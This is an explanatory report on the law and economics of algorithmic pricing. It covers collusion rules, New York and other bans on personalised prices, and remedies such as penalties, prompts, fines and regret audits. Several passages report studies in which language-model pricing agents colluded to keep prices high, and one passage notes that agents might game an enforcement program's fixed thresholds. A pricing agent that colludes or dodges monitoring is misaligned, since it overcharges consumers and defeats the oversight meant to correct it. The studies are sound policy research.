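### Europe and the United Kingdom

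The European Commission, which enforces Article 101, addressed algorithms in its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Under these, a company can't escape liability by blaming its pricing algorithm, because the algorithm is under its control, much as an employee is. The Commission accepts that companies may feed public data into pricing software, but if competitors put sensitive data into one supplier's shared tool, this could amount to collusion. The guidelines therefore treat shared vendors much as the Third Circuit does, and still require some form of coordination between companies.

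UK law has a close copy of Article 101. In a 2018 paper on pricing algorithms, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) considered shared vendors a more immediate risk than agents that learn to collude on their own. In 2021, it noted that simulations had shown such learning was possible, but that there was still little evidence of it from real markets.

The CMA can also investigate a whole market and impose remedies if some feature of that market harms competition, even if no company has broken the law. This power makes the agreement requirement less important. Germany gave its competition authority a similar power in 2023. The Commission considered one for itself in 2020 but dropped the idea. With such a power, an authority could in principle limit how often petrol stations receive one another's prices, or require agents to test price cuts more often, without showing that there was an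 agreement. It would still have to show that the agents were keeping prices high.

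## Personal prices in law: disclosure, bans and exceptions

Laws against price-fixing don't apply when a night pharmacy charges one father $400 for an inhaler, because the pharmacy hasn't agreed on the price with a rival. In the United States, even a monopolist may charge whatever buyers will pay, provided it won its position lawfully. The Robinson-Patman Act of 1936 does restrict price discrimination, but it protects businesses that compete with each other, such as two grocers who buy from the same wholesaler, so it doesn't cover shoppers who pay different prices for the same charger.

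European competition law goes a little further, because Article 102 of the EU treaty bans dominant companies from imposing unfair prices. Under a 1978 ruling on the price of bananas, the test is whether the gap between price and cost is excessive and, if so, whether the price is unfair in itself or compared with competing products. A $400 price for an inhaler might well count as unfair, but somebody would first have to show that the pharmacy was dominant. Authorities have mostly used the rule against drug makers that sharply raised the prices of old medicines, not against shops.

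Consumer protection law bans deceptive and unfair practices. For example, Target paid $5 million in 2022 to settle a suit by Californian prosecutors who accused it of showing customers different prices in the shop and in its car park, according to *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026). Privacy law limits what sellers may do with data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation stops a company from reusing personal data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. This would have been a problem for ZipRecruiter, whose customers answered questions mainly to find suitable applicants. Discrimination law protects characteristics such as race and sex, but generally not poverty or urgency.

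Since 2025, American states and cities have also passed laws specifically about personalised prices. Some require a label, and others forbid the price.

### Rules that require a label

New York's disclosure law defines personalised algorithmic pricing as "dynamic pricing set by an algorithm that uses personal data", and dynamic pricing as pricing that "fluctuates dependent on conditions". Personal data include anything that could reasonably be linked, even indirectly, with a specific consumer or device. A business that shows a New York consumer such a price must put this notice next to it: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA".

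The statute, as reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 349-A*, exempts insurers, many financial institutions, and offers to existing subscribers below their current price. The state's attorney general must first send the business a letter saying how to fix the violation and by when. If the business continues the violation, a court can order it to stop and impose a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation, without proof that anyone suffered a loss.

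The National Retail Federation, a trade association, sued, arguing that the label violates retailers' freedom of speech. Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* notes that the law survived the challenge in a federal court in Manhattan. The judge, Jed Rakoff, treated the label as a plain statement of fact. A state can compel a business to make such a statement if it is reasonably related to a legitimate aim, such as informing shoppers. Businesses have had to comply since 10 November 2025, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

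The policy statement that the FTC proposed on 19 August 2026 calls for more detailed disclosure. Where shoppers reasonably expect a price not to depend on their data, the seller should disclose that it does, on what basis, and which types of data it used (Baker McKenzie's *FTC proposes enforcement framework for personalized pricing* (2026) quotes the central passage). Calling such a price "exclusive" would probably be misleading. Explaining that the seller estimated it from past purchases on the same account might be enough, according to the anoni.net community's *New York City's surveillance pricing ban bill* (2026).

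Sidley's *Antitrust and Competition Update* (2026) lists varying prices that the draft doesn't treat as personalised: prices that follow supply and demand for everyone in the same market, regional differences due to taxes or local conditions, and insurance and credit prices, which depend on the customer's individual risk.

The statement would have no legal force of its own, as Truth on the Market points out. It announces how the FTC intends to use its existing Section 5 power against unfair or deceptive practices. Congress hasn't given the agency authority to ban personalised pricing in all circumstances, and a footnote leaves open whether a fully disclosed price can still be unfair. The comment period was due to close on 25 September, after an extension described in DLA Piper's *FTC seeks comment on proposed enforcement policy statement regarding personalized pricing* (2026). The anoni.net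 community found no final version by mid-November.

Since May 2022, EU law has required online sellers to tell consumers before they buy if they personalised the price "on the basis of automated decision-making". Sellers don't have to say which data they used or whether the price went up or down. The wording fits a pricing agent well, but a seller whose staff approve each price might argue that the rule doesn't apply. The European Commission has been preparing a broader consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act, which may also cover personalised pricing. The Commission's work programme scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so new duties are probably years away.

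### Rules that forbid the price

New York's legislature passed the One Fair Price Act on 4 June 2026. It would replace the label with a ban on surveillance pricing, in which an algorithm "uses personal data to offer different prices" for the same product. The ban applies even if the algorithm sets only part of the price. The bill, New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2025), then takes certain discounts out of the definition:

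- Discounts for people who knowingly join a loyalty programme. The programme may have tiers based on past purchases if the seller discloses them.
- Discounts for broad groups such as veterans, teachers and the elderly, if customers identify themselves and the seller doesn't infer it.
- Discounts based only on what a customer has bought from that seller before, if the seller says so. Online marketplaces have a narrower version of this exception.

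In each case, everyone who meets the disclosed conditions must get the discount, and the seller may not combine purchase history with other personal data. The bill also exempts insurance, prices based on creditworthiness, and prices that the law requires or expressly authorises. Penalties run up to $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for each later one, and a court can order refunds and damages. Wilson Sonsini also describes penalties tied to profits and a duty to disclose dynamic pricing, but neither is in the bill's text.

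Governor Kathy Hochul hadn't signed the bill by 13 November, Smalley reports, and has until 31 December to act. Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* explains that she could also sign it on condition that the legislature amends it in January. The ban would take effect 180 days after the bill became law.

New York City's council voted 44 to 5 on 12 November for its own ban, with nearly the same definition and similar exceptions. The bill was still awaiting Mayor Zohran Mamdani's signature in early December, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 891* (2026), though he supports it. Under the bill, small businesses that operate mainly from physical premises in the city can avoid a fine for a first violation by correcting it and refunding customers within 30 days. Consumers can ask which personal data a business considered in setting a price, and how. Seattle had adopted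 a similar ban in October.

Three other states have passed narrower bans.

| | What it covers | Main rule | Maximum penalty or other remedy | Effective date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, disclosure law | Most consumer goods and services | Label | $1,000 per violation | November 2025 |
| New York, One Fair Price Act | Most consumer goods and services | Ban, except for listed discounts | $5,000, then $20,000 | 180 days after becoming law |
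| New York City | Most consumer goods and services | Ban, except for listed discounts | $1,000 per violation | One year after becoming law |
| Maryland | Untaxed food from large shops and delivery services | No higher personal price | State consumer law penalties, after 45 days to fix the problem | October 2026 |
| Connecticut | Retailers and delivery services | Ban, with exceptions | Not specific to pricing | July 2027 |
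| Connecticut | Other online sellers | Label on increased prices | Not specific to pricing | July 2027 |
| New Jersey | Groceries, household and beauty products | Ban, with exceptions | Damages, which a court may triple | August 2027 |

Maryland's law uses the term "dynamic pricing", confusingly, for a price that is specific to one consumer and based on that consumer's data. It applies to shops of at least 15,000 square feet. An earlier version also covered higher prices for a "group of consumers", but the legislature dropped those words. This could be a large gap, because pricing agents usually learn a price for a market segment. If a supermarket's agent charges everyone in one segment more for milk, the shop can argue that the price isn't specific to any one customer. Connecticut and New Jersey cover groups explicitly.

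Maryland also has to decide what counts as a "higher" price, which depends, as at ZipRecruiter, on the price used for comparison. The Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, raised the same problem with the FTC and suggested comparing personalised prices with a retailer's real internal baseline. The One Fair Price Act uses a "reference price", which the seller must have openly offered to the public for a substantial and recent period. This makes it harder for sellers to invent a high list price and call everything below it a discount.

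China has had rules on personalised prices for longer. Chinese consumers complain that companies use big data to overcharge regular customers, such as when a travel app quotes a frequent customer more than a new one. Since November 2021 the Personal Information Protection Law has banned "unreasonable" price differences between individuals when a company uses automated decision-making. Fines for serious violations can reach 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover. A consumer protection regulation in force since July 2024 bans companies from charging customers different prices for the same product on the same terms without their knowledge.

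The word "unreasonable" leaves more to judgement than New York's lists do. China's 2021 competition guidelines for dominant platforms allow time-limited offers to new users, so a price can be lawful even if regular customers pay more than new ones.

### Four chargers and two New York laws

Suppose an online shop sells phone chargers to New Yorkers for $8, and its agent can vary the price. The two state laws treat a loyalty discount, a coupon for hesitant buyers and a price based on a proxy for income differently. For the income proxy, the result also depends on which feature the agent uses.

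| What the agent does | One Fair Price Act | Disclosure law |
|---|---|---|
| Gives regular customers a posted discount | Allowed | Probably needs the label |
| Sends a coupon only to hesitant buyers | Banned, unless anyone can use the coupon | Needs the label |
| Charges owners of new phones more | Banned | Needs the label |
| Charges more in areas without a rival shop | Perhaps allowed | Needs the label |

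Under the loyalty discount, members who bought at least three items last year pay $7. The Act permits this if the shop posts the terms, applies them to every member who qualifies and doesn't also use browsing data or other information. Under the disclosure law, purchase history is personal data, so the $7 price probably needs the label, although a lawyer could argue that a fixed discount doesn't "fluctuate". The warning would then appear next to a price cut. Connecticut avoids this by exempting discounts and requiring the words "THIS PRICE WAS INCREASED USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA" only for other prices.

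The exception for purchase history also covers discounts for first-time buyers, so the Act doesn't ban loyalty penalties outright. A pharmacy that charges regulars $9 and newcomers $6 could continue to do so, provided $9 is a genuine public price and the pharmacy discloses the newcomers' discount.

Suppose a shopper puts a charger in her basket and leaves. The agent has learned that people who do this often buy at $6, so it emails her a $2 coupon that works only for her. An abandoned basket isn't a past purchase, so no exception covers the coupon. The Business Council of New York State (2026), a business lobby, made this complaint about an earlier version of the bill, using the example of a winter coat. The version that passed lets sellers promote a discount to win back a customer, but the discount must be generally available without the use of personal data. On the most natural reading,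 the shop may advertise a coupon to hesitant buyers alone, as long as anyone can use it.

Under the disclosure law, the private coupon is legal if the shop labels it. Some customers would then work out that they can get a discount by abandoning a full basket, which would save them money at the shop's expense.

In the third case, an agent charges $8 to people with the newest phones and $4 to everyone else. Nobody mentioned income, but owners of new phones tend to have higher incomes. The Act bans the price difference, whether or not anyone noticed the connection to income, because the phone model is information that the shop can link to a specific device. The ban also takes away the $4 price that poorer customers were getting.

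The result may change if the agent uses delivery postcodes. Suppose it learns to charge $8 in areas with no other electronics shop, where some customers are poor and have no car. The Act doesn't count location as personal data if the customer knowingly provides it and the seller uses it "to assess local supply and demand conditions". The shop would have a respectable defence, because customers type in their own addresses and the lack of a rival shop is, on a plain reading, a local condition.

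The disclosure law's exception for location covers only fares for taxis and similar services, so this price would need a label today. If the Act replaces that law, a customer in such an area could lose the label and still not be protected by the ban. Courts might read the Act's exception more narrowly, since the drafters may have had delivery drivers and ride-hailing in mind. But a learning agent would be likely to start pricing this way without any plan to avoid the law, because it would treat a postcode that predicts sales like any other useful feature.

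### What the seller didn't know

To prove surveillance pricing under the One Fair Price Act, the attorney general would have to show that an algorithm used personal data, that customers were offered different prices for the same thing, and that no exception applied. The attorney general could show all of this from the agent's inputs and prices, even if the owner had only told it to earn profit. In a price-fixing case, by contrast, plaintiffs have to show that sellers agreed.

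The phrase "uses personal data to offer different prices" more naturally describes what the algorithm does, though a seller might argue that it implies a purpose. Where purpose matters, the bill says so explicitly. It separately bans collecting or sharing personal data "for the purpose of" surveillance pricing, so a shop that collects addresses to deliver parcels doesn't break that rule. A supplier that runs pricing software for a shop is also exempt unless it shows "reckless disregard" of what the shop is doing, but the shop itself has no such protection.

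Other laws also use tests based on results. New Jersey's definition covers algorithmic pricing that uses personal data and "results in price variation" among individuals or groups. Its attorney general can recover damages even for negligent violations. Maryland bars covered food shops and delivery services from using data that reveal a protected characteristic, even by implication, if this "has the effect" of denying someone an advantage that others get. An agent that learned to use surnames as a stand-in for ethnicity could break this rule even if nobody programmed it to. Under US federal law, by contrast, a customer who alleges racial discrimination in an ordinary purchase usually has to prove that it was intentional.

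The FTC's draft is less clear on this point because it defines personalised pricing by the amount a company "believes" a consumer is willing to spend. An agent may have learned only that $8 earns more than $4 from people with new phones. The seller could then argue that it never believed anything about them, but this probably wouldn't help it much, because the duty to disclose depends on whether prices vary with personal data, and a practice can be deceptive under Section 5 without any intent to deceive.

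NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected to the New York City bill partly because it imposes strict liability, or liability without fault. Partnership for New York City's *Partnership Testimony on Surveillance Pricing* adds that penalties could become astronomical for a company that sets millions of individual prices a month. Both commented on the bill as introduced, but the worry also applies to the version that passed. If an agent wrongly personalised 100,000 prices, the maximum fine would be $100 million, even if each customer overpaid by only ten cents. A penalty linked to the overcharge would make more sense for honest mistakes, though a small one might not persuade a large seller to check what its agent has learned.

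Violations are hard to detect even when the law doesn't require proof of intent. A shopper sees only her own price, and an authority needs a reason to ask for the seller's records. New York City's right to request an explanation could help. A seller can list an agent's inputs fairly easily, but would find it much harder to explain how a neural network with hundreds of inputs arrived at a price of $8.

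### Leave it alone, label it or ban it

The Daily Economy's *'Surveillance Pricing' Is Just Pricing* argues that data-driven prices direct goods to those who value them most, and that using data doesn't protect a firm from competition. It treats dynamic and personalised prices as much the same thing. This weakens the argument, because a personal price is weak evidence of whether a product is scarce.

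A better argument for leaving the practice alone is that it allows discounts. Personalised prices can bring in buyers who couldn't afford a single price set for everyone, and can make rivals compete harder for each customer. There is also little public evidence that sellers are using personal data to overcharge people, and existing law already covers deception. Uber's spokesman told Kim (2026), in *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*, that New York City's ban would hurt small restaurants, which use Uber Eats to target discounts at people based on their searches and past orders. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, replied that the ban wouldn't affect discounts. Her reply is too simple if the city's exceptions work like the state's, which don't include discounts based on searches.

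The case against regulating personal prices depends on competition, but customers can't easily compare prices if they don't know that theirs is personal. Learning agents may also fail to compete. Evidence is lacking partly because sellers keep their pricing secret, which is a reason to require disclosure.

Disclosure keeps the discounts and lets customers react, for instance by logging out or trying another shop. It works best if it names the data used to set the price. In the lottery-ticket experiment, people apparently didn't realise that their taste in films would affect the price. New York's label wouldn't have helped them, but the FTC's version might have. People could stop reading labels if they see too many, especially if every loyalty discount carries one.

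Critics of disclosure object that a notice "does not lower the price or offer a way around it", in the words of NYC Food Policy Center's *New York Takes On Surveillance and Dynamic Pricing*. This is the strongest argument for a ban, because the customers who are easiest to exploit are often those who can't go elsewhere. A ban on personal data also suits learning agents, because an authority only has to check what data the agent was given. It doesn't have to work out whether the agent was responding to poverty, panic or inattention, which the agent's own records may not reveal. George Slover of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Smalley that shoppers used to have the advantage of being essentially anonymous when a seller set its price. A ban would restore some of that anonymity.

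Supporters of bans also want customers to be able to sue. Tobin-Miyaji and Anders (2026), of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argued that private suits would save the city money and deter sellers, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection asked for them too. NetChoice warned that vague definitions would invite speculative claims. Legislators dropped private suits from the One Fair Price Act during negotiations, and Maryland's law rules them out. Without private suits, enforcement of a ban depends on the authority's budget and its access to sellers' data.

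For a phone charger or headphones, a label showing what data was used and whether the price went up seems better than a ban, since most buyers can shop around and some would lose a discount under a ban. For things people need urgently, a label does very little, and the case for a ban is much stronger. Maryland and New Jersey have started with groceries, which fits this reasoning only partly, because most people can choose between supermarkets. Maryland's ban on higher personal prices covers food but not medicine, so it wouldn't stop a pharmacy there from charging the father $400 for the inhaler.

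## Misspecified objectives: whose error it is and how it might be corrected

The owner of a night pharmacy tells its pricing agent to maximise long-run profit. The agent quotes $400 for an inhaler to a father whose child is having an asthma attack, because he will pay it. The agent has followed her instruction. Whether she made a mistake depends on what she wanted and on whether anyone else's wishes should count.

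Owners also tell human managers to maximize profit, but a manager understands limits that the instruction leaves out. She assumes that the owner doesn't want to end up in court, and she has her own reasons to be careful, because price-fixing can lead to prison in the United States. A Q-learning agent gets a profit figure after each round but has none of this background. A language model is somewhere in between. Its training data covers cartels, but several models still fixed prices in Andon Labs' simulated vending business.

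The words "long-run" matter because only a patient agent has a reason to keep up a reward-punishment scheme. With personal prices, the agent's patience might help buyers instead, because customers who find out they overpaid tend to order less afterwards.

### Three owners with the same instruction

Suppose three owners each run an umbrella shop with a pricing agent. Each owner told the agent to maximise long-run profit, and each shop's price rose to $5.50 and stayed there.

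A shop owner who wanted lawful profit would be horrified to find, in her pricing agent's outbox, a message to the shop across the road proposing a minimum price. The objective she gave the agent was misspecified by her own standard, and she would pay to have it fixed.

The contented owner never thought about how the agent would make money, but he likes the result, so the objective is misspecified only by society's standard. It leaves out the interests of the buyers, who now pay $1.50 more for an umbrella.

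The silent owner had read the research and expected the agents to learn to keep prices high. She chose settings that made this likely and told nobody. Her instruction isn't an error, and it lets her say later that she only asked for profit.

An owner's category can change. A surprised owner who reads the message in March and is still running the same agent in June has become a contented one. Luck also matters. Chica and colleagues proved that identical agents can lock in either a competitive price or a high one, so one owner can end up overcharging consumers while another who made the same decisions does not.

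### Why a firm might answer for what its agent learns

The argument for holding the firm responsible is the same for all three owners:

1. The firm chose to let software set its prices, and it chose the objective and the data.
2. The firm can watch the prices, cap them or switch the agent off, and buyers can't.
3. The firm keeps the extra profit.
4. Whoever controls an activity and profits from it should answer for the harm it does to others.
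5. So the firm should answer for harm that its agent learns to do, even if nobody at the firm intended it.

Employers answer for what their staff do at work on much the same grounds. An authority can order the surprised owner to stop and to repay the extra profit without accusing her of cheating anyone. It seems right to reserve prison and punitive fines for owners who knew, since she meant no harm and it would be unfair to treat her like someone who called a rival to fix prices. But the silent owner's records may look just like the contented owner's, and a rule that applied only to proven intent would reward owners for not looking.

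A second objection is that the owner couldn't have foreseen the result. In late 2026, after years of published experiments, this is hard to believe as a general excuse, though an owner could know that some agents learn to keep prices high without knowing that this one would. A better question is whether the owner could easily have checked what the agent had learned. A small shop that rents software and keeps the default settings probably can't. Its supplier can, and the supplier also chose the defaults, so there is good reason to make it share the responsibility.

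The argument is weakest for apparent collusion. If shop A's agent never learned that undercutting is profitable, the complaint against A is that it missed a profit, and nobody has a duty to take every available profit. Making A fix its software would be reasonable, but making it repay buyers would be harsh, especially since the price would also have fallen if shop B's agent had learned to undercut.

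The owner's attitude also affects which remedies can work. The surprised owner will install a fix herself if somebody offers her one. The other two won't, because returning to the competitive price would cost each of them $2.25 a day.

### A penalty inside the learning rule

The most direct fix is to change the objective. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets*, simulated two platforms that each charge two groups of users, as a games console maker charges players and developers. The platforms' Q-learning agents saw only public prices. A US Senate bill introduced that January would have banned pricing algorithms that use rivals' nonpublic data, so it would have missed these agents. The paper therefore suggests subtracting a penalty in the Q-learning rule:

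*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α) × *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α × [π + δ × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − ρ × (*e*₁ + *e*₂)]

Here *e*₁ is the amount by which the platform's price for one group exceeds the average of all platforms' prices for that group, or zero if it doesn't. *e*₂ is the same for the other group, and ρ is now the size of the penalty.

The researchers tested this in two markets with strong network effects, where users gain a lot from the presence of other users. Without a penalty, the profit gain index was above 70 per cent in both. It fell to about 30 per cent with a ρ of roughly 0.2 in one market and 0.3 in the other. However, the same agents reach 30 per cent without network effects, so these penalties removed only the collusion that network effects had added.

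The penalty ρ has to outweigh the profit from a high price, which varies by market, so the right size for ρ varies too. Chica and colleagues list four factors: the agents' patience, the variety of users' tastes, the strength of network effects and the value of staying out of the market. A regulator would have to estimate all of these and keep the estimates up to date. A penalty that is too small does little, while one that is too large can leave the platforms earning less than ordinary competitors would.

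The formula also fails to penalize two umbrella shops that both charge $5.50, because neither is above the average. The penalty discourages each agent from charging more than the other while they are learning, which makes them less likely to reach $5.50 together, but it has no effect once both charge that price. It would also penalize a shop that charges more because its umbrellas are better. The contented and silent owners have no reason to install it, and the paper acknowledges that it can work only if regulators enforce it.

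### Telling the agent not to collude

If a pricing agent runs on a language model, its owner can add the missing part of the objective in plain words. Keppo and colleagues told agents running on GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion, without saying how. The average price charged by two patient agents fell from 2.31 to 1.04, 29 per cent below the competitive price. The difference is large, though there were only five runs of each kind.

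The correction is also too large. Supplying a unit costs 1.00, so at a price of 1.04 each seller earns about a tenth of what ordinary competitors earn. The instruction seems to have replaced the goal of making a profit instead of limiting how the agents pursued it. Even the surprised owner would probably delete the instruction after a month of such low profits. Keppo and colleagues add that firms may have no incentive to use such a prompt, and that an authority may not be able to verify that they do.

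A milder wording had a smaller effect. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) used DeepSeek-V3.1 and the two prompts from Fish and colleagues, with seven runs per condition. Its collusion index measures prices, where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

| Version of the first prompt | Average price | Collusion index | Runs above the competitive price |
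|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning that the market is monitored | 1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Expected damages subtracted from profit | 1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |

In the last row, the simulation reduced the profit that each agent saw by the chance of detection multiplied by the overcharge it had built up so far, so the agents found high prices less profitable. The prompt contained no warning, nobody told the agents about the deduction, and Garra found no clear sign in their notes that they had noticed a regulator.

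Unlike the Q-learning penalty, this penalty still applies when both sellers charge the same high price. But calculating an overcharge requires knowing the competitive price, and that is easy only in a simulation. Garra also calibrated the size of the damages and tested only one model.

### Published rules with fines

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues simulated a market in which two language-model sellers choose how much of two products to supply. They ran it 90 times under each of three arrangements. The first had no rules, the second added text to each prompt forbidding collusion and dividing up the market, and the third had a ban with consequences.

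The third arrangement added a public rulebook and a program to enforce it. After each round, the program checked for signs of coordination, such as one seller dominating a product or both sellers changing their quantities together. A seller that showed these signs got a warning, then fines of 35, 75 and finally 100 per cent of the round's profit, and in the worst cases a suspension. It could later regain good standing. The agents read a notice about their status before every decision.

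Severe collusion occurred in 50 per cent of runs without rules, 44 per cent with the written ban and 6 per cent with enforcement. The program issued 427 fines but only 12 suspensions.

The idea behind the fines is a simple condition:

*p* × *S* ≥ π_C − π_N

The left side is the chance that the evidence triggers a sanction times the sanction's expected cost. The right side is the extra profit from colluding. Each umbrella shop gains $2.25 a day at $5.50, so if the daily chance of a sanction is one in ten, the sanction has to cost at least $22.50. This works for all three owners because it doesn't depend on anyone's good intentions.

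The result is impressive but partly circular. The researchers measured collusion by concentration and specialisation, which also triggered fines. Agents could see from the notices what the program was monitoring, so they may have learned to avoid those signs in particular. The researchers say that agents might game the fixed thresholds. Total profit was 16 per cent lower than in the runs without rules, but some of that difference is due to the fines.

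A brief instruction changed prices drastically in the Keppo experiment, so it is strange that a written ban did so little here. The model can't explain the difference, because both teams used GPT-5-mini, and in the two-product market it colluded somewhat more with the ban. Perhaps the task matters. An agent told not to collude on price can obviously comply by charging less, but concentrating on the product it makes more cheaply may look like sensible business, even to the agent itself. Neither team tested this, so a prompt's success in one market is weak evidence that it will work in another.

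### Auditing what the agent could have earned

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose to leave the agent alone and audit its records. The audit measures calibrated regret. For each price the seller used, the auditor works out whether replacing it with another price every time would have earned more, given what rivals were charging on those days. Written out, the regret is the largest value, over all possible replacements σ, of the average over rounds of

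(σ(*p*) − *c*) × *x*(σ(*p*)) − (*p* − *c*) × *x*(*p*),

where *p* is the price charged, *c* is the cost and *x* gives the seller's sales that round at any price.

If both umbrella shops charge $5.50, shop A could have earned $2.53 more a day by charging about $4.40. That $2.53 is its regret, so it fails the audit. If both charge $4, its regret is zero. The auditor doesn't need to know whether the agents would have punished a price cut or had never learned that one would raise profit, since the regret is the same in both cases. Each seller can also pass whatever its rivals do, so its owner has less of an excuse for failing, which supports the argument for holding the owner responsible.

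A patient agent that stays at $5.50 because B would retaliate fails the audit, even though it is maximising long-run profit as its owner asked. To pass, an agent has to take its rivals' current prices as given and charge the best price in response, so the audit amounts to a new objective.

A simpler audit would compare the seller's profit with what the best single price would have earned, but a seller with customer data could pass it by using a discount for some buyers to hide collusion over the rest. In an example from the paper, one of two sellers can recognise buyers with a low willingness to pay. It charges them 0.30 and charges everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price would have earned more, so the seller passes the simpler audit. It fails the stricter one because replacing only the 0.66 with 0.60 would have raised its profit.

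The main weakness is that the auditor may not know the seller's costs. If an umbrella cost shop A $3.25, charging $5.50 would be its best response to a competitor's price of $5.50. If the auditor accepts $3.25 as plausible, A passes, although its real cost is $1. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, found the same problem with simulated Q-learning agents. The agents' regret was high when the auditor allowed only a narrow range of costs, and low when the range went far beyond the true cost. Hartline, Wang and Zhang suggest that authorities investigate what costs are reasonable in each market.

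The auditor also has to estimate sales at prices the seller didn't charge. The 2024 version required the agent to have some chance of choosing each price in every round. The refined version drops this requirement and assumes the worst about untried prices, so a seller passes only if its regret would be low even then. Both versions need a lot of data, so they work better for busy online markets than for a landlord with 40 flats.

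A shop whose agent is bad at pricing would also fail. Hartline, Wang and Zhang reply that good algorithms are easy to find, and that a seller who wants profit has no sensible reason to use a bad one.

### Sending customers to the cheaper seller

An online marketplace can change how much a seller earns by cutting its price. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) studied rules that give more exposure to sellers who cut their prices. According to Keppo and colleagues, the study shows that platforms can destabilise collusion by steering demand towards cheaper sellers.

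Suppose the umbrella shops sell through a platform that moves two sales a day from the more expensive shop to the cheaper one. If B charges $5.50, A's best price cut is to about $4.88, which earns it $30.03 that day instead of the $22.78 it could earn without the platform's rule. If the shops then return to earning $18 a day each, as before, A will leave its price alone only if it values a dollar tomorrow at 81 cents or more today, compared with 53 cents without the rule.

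But the rule also makes price wars fiercer, since each shop gains by being one cent cheaper. If a war took both prices down to $2, each shop would earn only $8 a day, and the threshold would fall to 44 cents, making collusion easier to sustain than without the rule. One answer is to let the shop that cut its price keep its prominent position for a while even if its rival matches the cut, which makes punishment less effective. Such a rule has to consider past prices and treat the two shops differently, which sellers may see as unfair.

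The platform also has to want lower prices, and it may prefer higher ones if it takes a percentage of each sale. Petrol stations and landlords mostly reach customers without a platform that controls what customers see, and the rule doesn't help when the platforms are colluding, as in the simulations with a penalty term. Keppo and colleagues also note that the research on such rules concerns Q-learning agents, and language models may react differently.

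### What works against personal prices

Researchers designed these remedies to make sellers compete. Where there are rivals, this can also help customers who face personalized prices, because those prices tend to be lower when sellers undercut each other. The night pharmacy has no rival, so there is no cheaper seller to steer customers to, and its price can't be above the market average because its price is the average.

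The $400 inhaler would pass a regret audit. Charging each customer the most profitable price is the best response to the market, so the pharmacy has no regret. The charger shop that asks $4 from A customers and $8 from B customers would pass for the same reason. If the shop charged everyone $4 out of kindness, it would fail, unless the auditor believed that each charger cost the shop 21 cents or less instead of $2.

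A regulator could rewrite the penalty to apply when a customer's price exceeds the shop's own average price. In the charger shop, the average is $6, so each $8 quote to a B customer would incur a penalty on the $2 difference. But if ρ is more than 0.3, the shop's most profitable response is to charge everybody $8. Nobody would then pay more than the average, B customers would save nothing, and A customers would lose their $4 price.

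Prompts could, for example, forbid an agent to take advantage of an emergency, but neither Keppo and colleagues nor Garra tested anything like this. Fines look more promising. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues argue that their rulebook could be used in other markets with different detectors. Here, the detector could be a program that compares what customers pay for the same product at the same time. The fines would have to be large. The pharmacy makes an extra $360 on the inhaler, so if one such sale in 50 is detected, the fine must be at least $18,000 to offset the extra profit.

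Another approach is to take away the data, but removing a single customer feature often fails. Suppose B customers live in areas with no other electronics shop, and the charger shop deletes postcodes from its agent's data. The agent can still use delivery times to guess which group a customer belongs to, because they are slow for 90 per cent of B customers and 10 per cent of A customers.

| Delivery | Profit per customer at $4 | Profit per customer at $8 | Price the agent learns |
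|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | $1.89 | $3.90 | $8 |
| Fast | $1.81 | $1.50 | $4 |

Nine in ten B customers still face a price of $8, as does one in ten A customers, who would have paid $4 if the agent had kept the postcode. The shop earns about $2.86 per customer, compared with $3.00 with postcodes and $2.70 without any customer data. Deleting delivery times as well might only lead the agent to use another feature instead.

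Broader limits on data also have drawbacks. Keppo and colleagues cite Bimpikis and co-authors (2024), who showed that restricting firms' access to consumer data can harm consumers when the firms compete. Some data, such as rental records, show a landlord both what rivals charge and what tenants are willing to pay, so a rule about one affects the other.

An authority could instead check the results by comparing the average price in areas with and without a rival shop. This would catch the charger shop whichever feature the agent had used. But the auditor would need the postcodes to make the comparison, and the shop has deleted them.
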